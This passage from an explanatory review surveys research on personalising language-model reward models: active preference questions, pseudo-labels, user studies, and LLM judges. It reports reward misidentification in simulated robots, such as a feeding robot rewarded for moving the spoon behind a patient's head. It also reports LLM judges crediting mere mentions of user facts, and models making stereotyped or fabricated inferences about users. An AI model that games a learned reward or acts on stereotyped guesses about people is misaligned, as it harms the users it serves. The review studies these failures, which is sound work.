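Ordinary fine-tuning on one user's labels is riskier, because a model with thousands of trainable weights can usually fit any set of answers to four comparisons, including mistaken ones. A perfect fit to the labels is therefore no evidence that the model has learned the user's taste.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk with meta reward modelling (MRM), which describes each user by weights on only two shared reward functions and learns where those weights should start. The inner training loop starts from the shared weights and takes a single step towards fitting a few of one user's labels. The outer loop tests the resulting weights on that user's other labels, then adjusts both the starting weights and the reward functions so that the same step would have fitted those labels better.

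For example, a model might start with a weight of 1 on brevity and 0.5 on agreement. A new user prefers a response that is one unit shorter and one unit less agreeable than the alternative. The starting weights give that choice a 62% chance, so the update is proportional to the remaining 38%. With a step size of 1, the weights become 1.38 and 0.12. They would have changed less if they had already given the choice a higher probability. P-TTT's formula does not reduce the update for such choices.

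MRM also gives more weight in training to users whose choices it still predicts badly. These users may have unusual tastes or may have labelled carelessly, and the training loss alone can't show which.

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on PRISM's real participants. The pooled reward model predicted 64.4% of choices, and none of the five earlier personalised methods they tried did better. LoRe, which fits each user's weights without a learned starting point, predicted 63.0%, so personalising that way was less accurate than ignoring the user. MRM reached 65.3%. About half of its lead over the pooled model came from using a newer pretrained reward model, since it scored 64.9% with the older one that most of the rival methods used. Removing the meta-learning lowered MRM's accuracy to 63.1%.

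### Borrowing unlabelled responses

Another defence against overfitting is more data, and unlabelled responses are easy to get. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared pool of them. For each user, it predicts which responses in the pool the user would like, then trains on the predictions (called pseudo-labels) it is most confident about.

As explained earlier, Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. Suppose a model gives the two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the response the user rejected for the first prompt scores 99 points more than the one they preferred for the second, so no single threshold could separate liked responses from disliked ones. PerSPL therefore adds a small penalty during training that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. Both pairs in this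 example would then score close to 0.5 and −0.5.

Next, it fits a curve for each user that converts a response's score into the probability that the user chose it. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the system counts responses above 80% as liked and those below 20% as disliked, and skips the rest. It then trains a fresh model on the real labels and the pseudo-labels, and repeats the process.

For users in the training data, pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the centring step, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without it. For new users, pseudo-labels added between 0 and 0.6 points across the same four tests. These included one with real people's choices between summaries at two label budgets. PerSPL did better on Chatbot Arena, where it predicted 81.0% of new users' choices, compared with 78.1% for the pooled reward model, but only 19 new users took part.

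Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare, even when the dataset has the same name. In Xu and colleagues' tests on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users are built by mixing ten reward models, MRM predicted 92% of choices and the pooled reward model predicted 89%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the figures were 58% and 49%. Xu and colleagues used a much larger underlying model and more labels, and their simulated users seem to have agreed with one another on most pairs.

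Pseudo-labels also contain no new information about the user. They can make a model more consistent, but they repeat its initial assumptions. In the earlier example, the user's five choices fit a liking for brevity and one for agreement equally well. If the model gives both features equal weight, a short, critical response gets a middling score and the system skips it. If the model happens to favour brevity, it labels the same response as liked and trains on that label as though the user had provided it.

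## Which questions should the system ask to settle an ambiguity?

The user who chose the shorter, more agreeable reply five times might care only about brevity, only about agreement, or about both equally, with weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). The system can separate these hypotheses with a sixth comparison, between a short reply that disagrees with the user and a long one that agrees. The probability that the user picks the short reply is 88%, 12% or 50%, respectively.

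Suppose the system considers the three hypotheses equally likely and the user picks the short reply. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability of one third by the matching prediction, then rescales the results to add up to one. The probabilities become about 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33. The user now probably doesn't care only about agreement, but may well like both. If the user picks the short reply in a second pair of this kind, the probabilities become 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24.

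### Expected information gain

A comparison is an active query if the system chose it because the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the user. The usual way to score possible queries is by expected information gain, which starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p runs over the probabilities of the hypotheses. The expected gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by the probability the system assigns it. Three equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1.585 bits. Whichever reply the user picks in the sixth comparison, the entropy falls to 1.270 bits, so the expected gain is 0.315 bits.

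A seventh pair like the first five would not help the system distinguish between the three hypotheses. All three give the shorter, more agreeable reply an 88% chance of being picked, so either answer would multiply their probabilities by the same number, and rescaling would return them to their previous values. The system can't be sure which reply the user will pick, but only because the user might choose by mistake.

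Asking about the pair whose answer is hardest to predict is risky, because that pair may be two almost identical replies. Each reply then has a 50% chance of being chosen under every hypothesis about the user's preferences, so the answer doesn't help the system tell which hypothesis is right.

PReF, a method by Shenfeld and colleagues, fits a few weights per user. To choose a question, it finds the combination of features whose weight is least certain and generates two replies that differ in that combination. After the five choices in the example, that combination is more brevity with less agreement, so PReF would try to generate a pair like the sixth comparison. In the PReF experiments, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

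*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) describes a method that keeps a probability for each hypothesis about what the user prefers. It asks the question that comes closest to dividing the total probability equally between hypotheses that predict one answer and those that predict the other. Each hypothesis predicts one definite answer, so an even split means that the hypotheses disagree. Because users sometimes slip, the method lowers the probability of hypotheses that predicted wrongly instead of eliminating them. It might multiply their probabilities by 0.2 and the others by 0.8. Simulated users preferred the resulting responses to ones based on randomly chosen questions 76% of the time. But with four attributes, all fixed in advance, the method needed up to 20 answers from a perfectly consistent user and up to 40 from one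 who sometimes slipped.

### Early evidence from photographs

Active learning is an old method of choosing which examples to label, and it had a mixed record with small models. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tried it on image and text models already trained on large datasets. In their clearest test, a model had to sort photographs into land birds and water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background (land or water), so the labels did little to settle whether to sort by bird or by background.

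Repeatedly labelling the photographs on which the model had the lowest confidence picked out far more mismatched birds than random selection would have. This method reached random selection's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels. The savings were smaller on other tasks, where random selection needed 1.8 times as many labels for wildlife photographs, 1.6 times as many for spotting people near trees or buildings, and 1.3 times as many for Amazon reviews. For image models without pretraining, the method was no better than random selection and sometimes worse.

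Tamkin and colleagues' explanation is that a pretrained model already represents the bird and the background as separate features. A duck in a forest gives it conflicting signals, so its confidence drops on the photographs that would settle the ambiguity. A model without pretraining lacks these separate features, so it gets no such conflict. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to identify both the bird and the background from each model's internal features. The classifiers were right 40% of the time with pretraining and 31% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. That supports the explanation only modestly. Pretraining didn't help with satellite images or tumour tissue, which look little like the photographs the model had learned from.

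Asking about the least certain example worked here partly because the question of a bird's species has a correct answer. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the approach needs labels with little noise, which are hard to get when the labels record personal preferences.

### Asking about what the teacher neglected

In the October 2026 method by Merker and colleagues, mentioned earlier, a robot works out which features its teacher's demonstrations neglected before it asks anything. It sorts the features into three groups and revises its beliefs about each:

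| Group | How the robot identifies it | What happens to the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Statistical patterns in the demonstrations | It keeps them |
| Neglected | Statistical patterns in the demonstrations | It discards them and treats all weights as equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Ten votes by a language model | It pulls the weights towards zero |

The robot then chooses comparisons by expected information gain, which favours the neglected features because most of its uncertainty remains there. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

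In the simulations, a robot arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones. Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the movements chosen by the method scored on average 13.0% better than those chosen by standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest lead, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

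Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding the robot's incorrect inferences. A version that only suppressed the irrelevant features gained less, as did one that asked about the neglected features but kept the robot's incorrect inferences about them.

Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions, with the revised beliefs, the explanation, both or neither. Revising the beliefs and explaining the question each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and the two together worked best. Explanations also cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not reliably prefer the conditions with explanations. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves.

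The study is weaker evidence about personal taste because it measured how well people could convey an assigned goal. The researchers told participants what the robot should do, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the robot received the correct list of neglected features.

In use, the robot would have to work out that list itself, and it could make mistakes. If it wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it throws away good information. In the simulations, this put it behind at first, until the person's answers replaced what it had lost. Marking a feature that matters as irrelevant could be harder to repair. If the robot then asks the person to focus on something else, it interprets the answers as though that feature had not affected them.

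### Explanations that change the answer

An explanation that tells users what to focus on can reverse an honest choice. A user who gives brevity a weight of 2 and agreement a weight of 1 picks a short, critical reply over a long, agreeable one 73% of the time. But if the system asks the user to focus on agreement, and the user then ignores brevity, they pick the long reply 73% of the time.

Merker and colleagues' method allows for this by leaving brevity out of the formula when it interprets the second answer. But a user who ignores the request and picks the short reply would then appear to dislike agreement. Even a user who complies reveals nothing about how agreement trades off against brevity. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped over the first few questions, but performance then declined as the robot learned more about that feature and nothing about how it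 trades off against the others. The researchers suggest widening the instruction as the user answers more questions, but they have not tested this.

### Onboarding questions

A product can ask each new user a few questions before the first real request. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, did this for app screens that a language model designs on demand. Twenty people first judged the same 600 pairs of screens. A new user then judges eight pairs, which takes two to three minutes. The system treats each earlier participant as a hypothesis about the new user's preferences. Each answer raises the weight of the participants who would probably have made the same choice, and the system picks the next pair by expected information gain.

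The eight answers improved the system's predictions only slightly, from 61.1% of a new person's choices to 62.1%. With no answers, the system relied on the earlier participants equally.

In a live test with 12 new users, screens chosen by this system won 60% of their comparisons, against 51% for screens that a language model chose using the user's written description. Peng and colleagues credit the onboarding answers for much of this improvement. But the test did not include a version that used the earlier participants' judgements without the new user's answers, and the offline results suggest that such a version might have done nearly as well.

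*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a method that asks language-model users about their preferences directly. CAPE has a list of 15 criteria for a given task, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions, and the user rates one at a time or reports no preference. It has learned from other users' complete profiles how the ratings correlate. In one example, CAPE asks next about formal definitions if the user firmly rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user welcomes it.

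The researchers scored responses on a scale where a generic answer gets 0% and one written with the user's full profile gets 100%. After five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8%. A language model that had learned to ask questions through reinforcement learning averaged 68.5%, and on mathematics problems it asked everyone the same questions. Using the average user's preferences without asking anything scored 75.5%, so CAPE's five questions added about five points. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random reduced the number needed by roughly one. All the users were simulated, and they answered more consistently than real people are likely to.

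Both systems rely mostly on knowledge of other users. This helps a company with plenty of data, but the questions matter more for someone whose tastes differ from those of earlier users.

Models that receive no such help can make their answers worse by trying to adapt to the user. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 leading models on finding out what a user wanted and adapting to it, and reports that 29.0% of these attempts produced answers that suited the user less well than a generic reply.

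### Open questions in words

A comparison can only reveal preferences about the two options shown. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes, using open questions, yes-or-no questions, or borderline cases it invented for them to judge. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions on new cases.

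The interviews often gave better predictions than a paragraph the user had written or a set of labelled examples, and participants said the interviews took less effort. They also raised considerations that people had not thought of. Someone who writes that they like articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve, and a follow-up question can settle which.

Information gain is harder to calculate when answers are free-form. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) found that open questions far outperformed comparisons when a language model made the predictions. But a statistical model that tracked its uncertainty did better still, and it could use only comparisons.

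One way to choose a question is to simulate the answers. For each possible question, *CLAIM* (2026) generates an answer the user might give, has several language models respond to the original request again, and groups their responses by meaning. It favours the question that leads to the most agreement among the responses. This measures how much an answer would narrow down the response, but not how much it would benefit the user.

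### When a question is not worth asking

Information about the user can be useless for the task at hand. If the system can write a reply that is both short and agreeable, which all three hypotheses rank first, the sixth comparison would still provide 0.315 bits of information but would not change what the system does.

Suppose the system must choose between a short, critical reply and a long, agreeable one. If the three hypotheses are equally likely, each reply is worth 1 point on average. If the user answers the sixth comparison first, the better choice is worth 1.51 points on average. The question's value of information is therefore 0.51 points, and the system should ask it only if interrupting the user does less than 0.51 points of harm.

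*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that makes this calculation with a language model's estimates. It lists possible intentions behind a request, simulates the user's answers, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking. In a simulated household where it had to cook to someone's taste, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain was about as accurate but asked more clarifying questions.

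The assistant also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answer afterwards. Showing a draft can be the easiest way to ask, as long as a wrong first attempt does no damage. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions when the researchers gave them more time to think. All the users in these tests were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may skip a question that would help only in combination with another.

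### What asking cannot fix

Every method that scores questions by information gain needs a list of hypotheses, and an answer can only shift probability among them. This is enough to resolve an underspecified objective if the correct hypothesis is on the list and some available question distinguishes it from the others.

Such a question isn't always available. Merker and colleagues also ran their method on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. Few of the stored movements stayed clear of both, so few comparisons could teach the robot to balance the two. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife still passed closer to it after ten questions chosen by standard active learning. The same problem arises with a chatbot if all its replies hedge equally, because no pair would show whether the user likes hedging. PReF can generate new pairs as needed, but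 it can vary them only along features it has already learned.

If the objective is misspecified, good questions can make matters worse. The user in the earlier example cares only about accuracy and picks the accurate reply 88% of the time. Suppose the system asks this user ten questions like the sixth comparison, and the accurate reply is the short one in five of them and the long one in five. The user will pick the short reply about half the time. If the split is exactly even, the system becomes 97% sure that the user likes brevity and agreement equally. It then expects another such question to gain only about 0.01 bits, so it has no reason to keep asking, and it never asks about accuracy.

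An open-ended question might reveal that the user cares about accuracy, because they can reply that they choose whichever answer is right. The developer still has to give the system a way to represent accuracy before that reply can affect the system's scores.

If the assumed model of how people choose is wrong, another option is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare a vehicle's routes in a simple game. They showed some participants the quantities that a given model assumes people use, trained others to apply the model, and reworded the question for a third group. All three approaches brought choices closer to at least one of the models they tested, though rewording worked only in some settings. The researchers knew the true rewards in the game, so they could check that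 the answers had become more informative. A chatbot company doesn't know a user's true rewards, and would find it hard to tell whether a question had clarified a preference or suggested it.

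## Does it work for real people?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from simulated users. Volunteers also tested two of the methods, PReF and FSPO, by choosing between an answer fitted to them and an ordinary one. In both studies, they preferred the fitted answer about two-thirds of the time.

### Two small studies

To test PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with science or engineering backgrounds. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two answers, and picked one answer or neither. PReF used the first 15 choices to learn the person's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it fitted to the volunteer. The volunteers did not know that the two halves differed. The fitted answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

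The researchers could not retrain GPT-4o, so they generated many revisions of its answer, each with a random pair of traits such as humorous and formal. PReF then picked the revision that scored highest for each volunteer, so volunteers always compared the original answer with a revision. Some revisions may be better for everybody, and nobody saw a revision chosen at random or for someone else, so the study can't separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of fitting the answer to the person.

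Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on 50 people, balanced by gender and continent, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person labelled nine pairs and then chose between two answers to each of eleven new questions, which were everyday requests for advice or recommendations, such as for a good podcast. People preferred FSPO's answer in 68.2% of comparisons with its 3-billion-parameter starting model and 72.3% of comparisons with a version of that model fine-tuned on responses from the training data. The paper's headline figure is 70%. The researchers also matched the answers for length, formatting and the number of viewpoints they presented, which removed several reasons a person might choose an answer that didn't suit them better.

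Neither rival, however, had learned from everyone's pooled choices. In the test with synthetic users, a model given only pooled training won 72% of comparisons with the same starting model, so general improvement could explain most of the result with real people. The researchers also used participants' age group, gender and continent to choose questions, which may have given the model information about each person regardless of their labels. They could easily have run a better control by showing people the responses meant for somebody else, because the study's interface used responses computed in advance for every possible set of choices.

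An appendix to the FSPO paper reports a much larger effect on PRISM, where the choices come from real people. FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. This is hard to reconcile with the tests by Cai and colleagues, in which the best personalised method reached 65.3% on PRISM and the pooled model 64.4%. The appendix gives few details of how the data were divided, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

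### What a win rate of 67% means

A win rate averages over people. It would be 67% if everyone preferred the fitted answer two times in three, or if one person in three always preferred it and the rest chose at random. PReF's results look more like the second case, because some volunteers chose the fitted answer almost every time while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven traits in their training data, such as length, formality and humour, left out whatever the indifferent volunteers cared about.

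The wide interval also suggests large differences between people. If the 420 test choices had been independent, the interval would have run from about 62.5% to 71.5%, less than half its actual width. The binomial test in the FSPO study treats the choices as independent even though each person made eleven of them, so its p-value of less than one in a hundred million overstates the certainty.

People in these studies preferred the whole system's output to the alternative they were offered, but the studies don't show how much of that preference depended on the labels.

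### Why researchers simulate users

Simulated users are cheap and can label thousands of pairs, and researchers know what each one is supposed to prefer. They can also supply data that people rarely provide, such as the labels from different users on the same pairs that PReF needs.

PersonalLLM simulates each user as a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is the form that LoRe and similar methods assume. Success on these simulated users is therefore no evidence that real people's preferences have that form.

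Other simulated users are language models prompted to act as people. For one of PReF's datasets, the researchers told GPT-4o that it was a judge who preferred two named traits, and they used the same list of traits to write the responses. The users therefore had clear, lasting preferences about the traits that varied between responses. Real people can be inconsistent, and may care about something that is the same in every response.

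The same problem can be harder to notice when the dataset comes from real people. In PReF's tests on PRISM, a language model supplied the participants' extra labels and also judged the results. In its judgments, PReF with ten labels won 80.2% of comparisons with unpersonalised answers, while answers based on instructions that participants had written for chatbots won 61.9%. The result would be more convincing if the participants had judged the answers themselves.

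Language-model judges can also reward the appearance of personalisation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 100 synthetic profiles and uses Claude Sonnet 4 to score the open-ended answers. One of its three scales measures whether an answer shows awareness of the user's preferences, on the reasoning that a model aware of them would mention them. People do not seem to value such mentions much.

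### When people do the judging

That finding comes from *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), which replaced synthetic data with human data at three steps: extracting facts about a user from past conversations, deciding which facts matter for a new prompt, and writing an answer that uses them. The study used 550 conversations by 50 real users.

At the first step, extracting facts, models did worse with real conversations than with synthetic ones, and human annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts. At the second step, annotators judged that about 20% of the facts should affect the answer, while language models chose 40–60%. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.60 between language models, 0.43 between people, and 0.30 between a model and a person. So when one language model plays the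 user and another judges the answer, their agreement is weak evidence that a person would agree.

At the third step, five models each wrote a generic answer and a personalised one using facts that the annotators had marked as relevant. Annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. Even the personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only slightly above neutral. All the language-model judges gave higher ratings than people did. Several also gave extra credit to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, though such mentions made almost no difference to the human annotators' ratings.

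The researchers then trained small reward models to predict the human ratings. These reached a correlation of only about 0.3, but the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. If each rating combines a shared judgement with independent noise, a model that predicted the shared judgement perfectly would correlate at about 0.57 (√0.325) with one annotator's ratings and about 0.77 with the average of three. The reward models therefore fell well short of the highest achievable correlation, which is itself below 1.

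A more basic problem with the ratings is that the three annotators judged answers meant for other people, so they might have seen no benefit in an answer that suited its user perfectly. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. Their study is good evidence against trusting language-model judges, but weaker evidence that personalisation fails the people it is for. It also tested personalisation based on written facts about users, not labelled comparisons.

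### Does a more accurate reward model choose better text?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test of reward models built from 2,830 questions, each from a different person and with a list of points that mattered to them. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered the points and another that avoided them, and a reward model passed if it scored the first higher. No model in the main test passed more than 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society.

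These scores are weaker evidence of personalisation than they seem, because the models saw nothing about the person asking. The models beat chance partly because many of the points, such as practical advice, are things most people want. The rejected answers were also a little worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98–99% when it received the list of points, so the pairs were clear enough.

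Information about the user was hard to use well. Adding the person's earlier questions to the input made off-the-shelf reward models less accurate. Turning that history into a predicted list of points restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Among reward models trained from a 3-billion-parameter base, an ordinary one without a summary of the user's history beat four personalised methods in all three areas. But each person had asked only one question, so the researchers had to adapt those methods to work without labelled comparisons from the user. The result doesn't show how the methods would perform with the data they were designed for.

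Unusually, the same paper also checks whether accuracy predicts the quality of the text a reward model selects. Six reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and then served as the reward for training it. A larger model scored the resulting answers against each person's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These results do not support the paper's claim that accuracy on its benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. InternLM2-1.8B, the reward model with the lowest accuracy in every area, led to the second-best answers in both tests.

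One likely reason is that the benchmark pairs answers written to be opposites, whereas best-of-N requires fine distinctions between candidates that are all fluent and relevant.

An experiment in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) helps show how much a system could gain from better selection. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 64 candidates for each prompt, with information about the user in its input. The tasks included headlines, tweets, long answers and explanations of why a product suits someone. The researchers scored each candidate by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording matches a reference text in the same order. The references were specific to each user, such as the headline that person had written.

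Picking the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score gave steadily better results as the pool grew to 64. The best of four general reward models captured at most 23% of that improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On the three question-answering datasets, its choice was no better than a single sample. The researchers conclude that the generating model can already write suitable text and that the hard part is recognising it.

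Selection is probably a weak point, but the size of the gap is less certain. Picking the best of 64 candidates by a noisy measure also rewards luck. BLEU, another measure of shared wording, chose the same best candidate as ROUGE-L in only 12–37% of pools. A person may well have liked a headline that shares few words with the one they wrote.

### Giving each user someone else's parameters

A system that has learned something about a person should do worse when it uses what it learned about somebody else. Ma, Zhang and Zhao ran this swapped-user test on explanations for Amazon, Yelp and Google reviewers. They retrained five earlier methods, including PReF, LoRe and PAL, alongside their own small ranking model, and had each pick from the same 64 candidates. They then replaced each user's fitted parameters or examples with another user's. ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008 for any of these methods.

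PReF scored 0.064 higher on the Amazon data than a method the researchers describe as close to random. At most about 1% of that advantage depended on whose parameters PReF used.

The test left little for the methods to add. Ma, Zhang and Zhao point out that the language model had the user's profile when it wrote the candidates, so much of the personalisation had already happened. The labels may also have been a problem. The researchers counted a candidate as preferred if it shared more wording with the reviewer's reference text, rather than asking reviewers to choose between candidates. If features such as a typical length raise that score for everybody, a method learns nearly the same thing from every user's labels.

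These methods may still be able to learn individual taste, since the data and the metric could account for the whole result. But the result shows that a method can gain a lot from "personal" data without using anything specific to the person, and the two volunteer studies did not rule that out.

The result of another swap depended heavily on the metric. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a method for choosing which records of a user's history to keep in a short profile. Replacing those records with another user's records on similar content lowered an index of output quality only from 100.0 to 99.1, but it reduced the profile's benefit in predicting the user's own text from 0.041 to 0.024 per token, a loss of about 41%. The profile therefore contained information about the individual that the quality index barely reflected.

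### What a convincing test needs

The users should be real people whose data was not used to build the system, and they should judge the answers written for them. They should also repeat some choices on another day to measure their consistency, which limits how accurately a model can predict their choices.

A swapped-user control shows whether the personal part of the system matters. Eldagla and colleagues measure the gain from personalisation as the accuracy of weights fitted to the user minus that of weights fitted to a random other user. A comparison with weights fitted to everyone's pooled preferences is just as necessary. Suppose personal weights predict 64% of a user's choices, another user's weights 58% and pooled weights 65%. The system has learned something real about the user, but the pooled weights would still serve them better.

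The choice of stranger also matters, because a random one may differ from the user in both taste and the topics they ask about. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) therefore tests random users, similar users and composites of several people. Its main ratio for similar users ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 depending on the random seed, so a single run could be misleading.

Reversing the user's labels, while keeping the questions and responses the same, checks whether the system takes account of which responses they preferred. Swapping in another person's comparisons can change the output even if the system ignores preferences, because the other person asked about different things. After reversal, the output should suit the user less well, though it needn't become the exact opposite, since a sensible system would still favour accurate answers. The models that Wang and colleagues tested with comparisons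 in their input would fail this check.

Best-of-N allows all of these controls to be run on the same candidates. For each new question, the system would choose one answer using the person's labels, one using pooled preferences, one using a stranger's labels and one using the person's labels reversed. The person would compare the answers without knowing how each was chosen. Every answer would come from the same model and the same pool, so none could win merely because it had been revised.

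Such a study would have to be larger than the existing ones. If people varied as much as PReF's volunteers seem to have, and truly preferred their own answers to a stranger's 55% of the time, the study would need at least 100 participants for a typical 95% interval to exclude 50%.

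## What happens when the system fills the gaps with guesses?

When a user's labels fit several accounts of what they want, the system's prior determines which one it adopts. A language model learns this prior implicitly from whatever tended to occur together in its training data, including facts about groups, stereotypes, and features that happened to accompany the preferred answers. This can lead to over-inference, where the system asserts or acts on claims about the user that the evidence does not support.

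If a user chooses the shorter, more agreeable reply five times, a model asked to describe them might write that they are a busy manager who dislikes being contradicted. The choices give no information about the user's job, and a dislike of contradiction is only one of the explanations that fit them.

### Rewards that latch on to the wrong feature

The clearest controlled demonstration comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks, with labels from a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

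| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the remaining distance shrank as the feeding went better, and the reward model learned to favour smaller values. But it used a signed distance, which turns negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated slightly with success, and the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45.0 points and the correct behaviour 3.4, so the fault was in the reward, not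 the policy training.

The feeding reward was underspecified, since examples with the spoon behind the head would have exposed the error. Tien and colleagues also produced a misspecified reward by hiding the food from the reward model. Success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Noisy labels also made the policies much worse. But with two of the four kinds of noise, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels.

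These reward models were small networks that read joint angles and distances. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, found a milder version of the problem in reward models for text. Their simulated labeller judged replies by truthfulness and instruction-following, giving instruction-following three times the weight. They tested the models on pairs in which the two qualities pulled in opposite directions. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in the training data and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy hardly changed (69.3% and 67.6%). The correlation in the full public dataset they used is 0.63.

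Their second experiment bears more directly on personalisation, because people usually label answers to questions they wrote themselves. One group of simulated users judged helpfulness and the other harmlessness, each with its own kind of prompt. The models knew each user's goal, but they correctly predicted fewer than 55% of a group's choices on the other group's prompts. Accuracy rose when each group had also labelled some of the other's prompts in training. Similarly, someone who has only asked about code has given no evidence about how they want health questions answered.

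### Stereotypes as a prior

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, measured how much a user's interests change a model's internal representation of that user. They ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In some, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to a particular group. A simple classifier then predicted the user's apparent group from the model's internal activity.

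After six rounds of conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, the classifier identified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Even when users had stated their gender, Llama's internal representation of them had the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time if their hobbies clashed with the gender they had given.

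The models rarely stated these assumptions when asked directly for the user's race or gender, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases. But when a user with such interests asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

### MirageBench

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, the largest test of over-inference in written answers. It uses 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model sees only three facts from each profile, such as a job at a start-up, a climbing trip and a cat that knocked over some coffee. Fifty of the people fit common stereotypes, 50 defy them and 50 do neither. Twelve models each performed six tasks for every person, and their answers contained 143,616 claims about the user.

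A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the claims into four classes. A grounded claim restates what the user said. A reasonable claim takes one common-sense step from the evidence, such as inferring that a user who mentions watching anime until 4am "might be a night owl". A stereotyped claim relies on the user's group, as when the system assigns a software engineer a modern, functional apartment. A fabricated claim has no basis in the evidence. Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference, even if they happen to match the hidden profile.

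To check the judge, one person classified 400 of the claims without seeing its verdicts. They chose the same class as the judge 89.8% of the time, and agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95.0% of the time. But a check with one annotator can't show how much people would disagree about which inferences are common sense and which are stereotypes.

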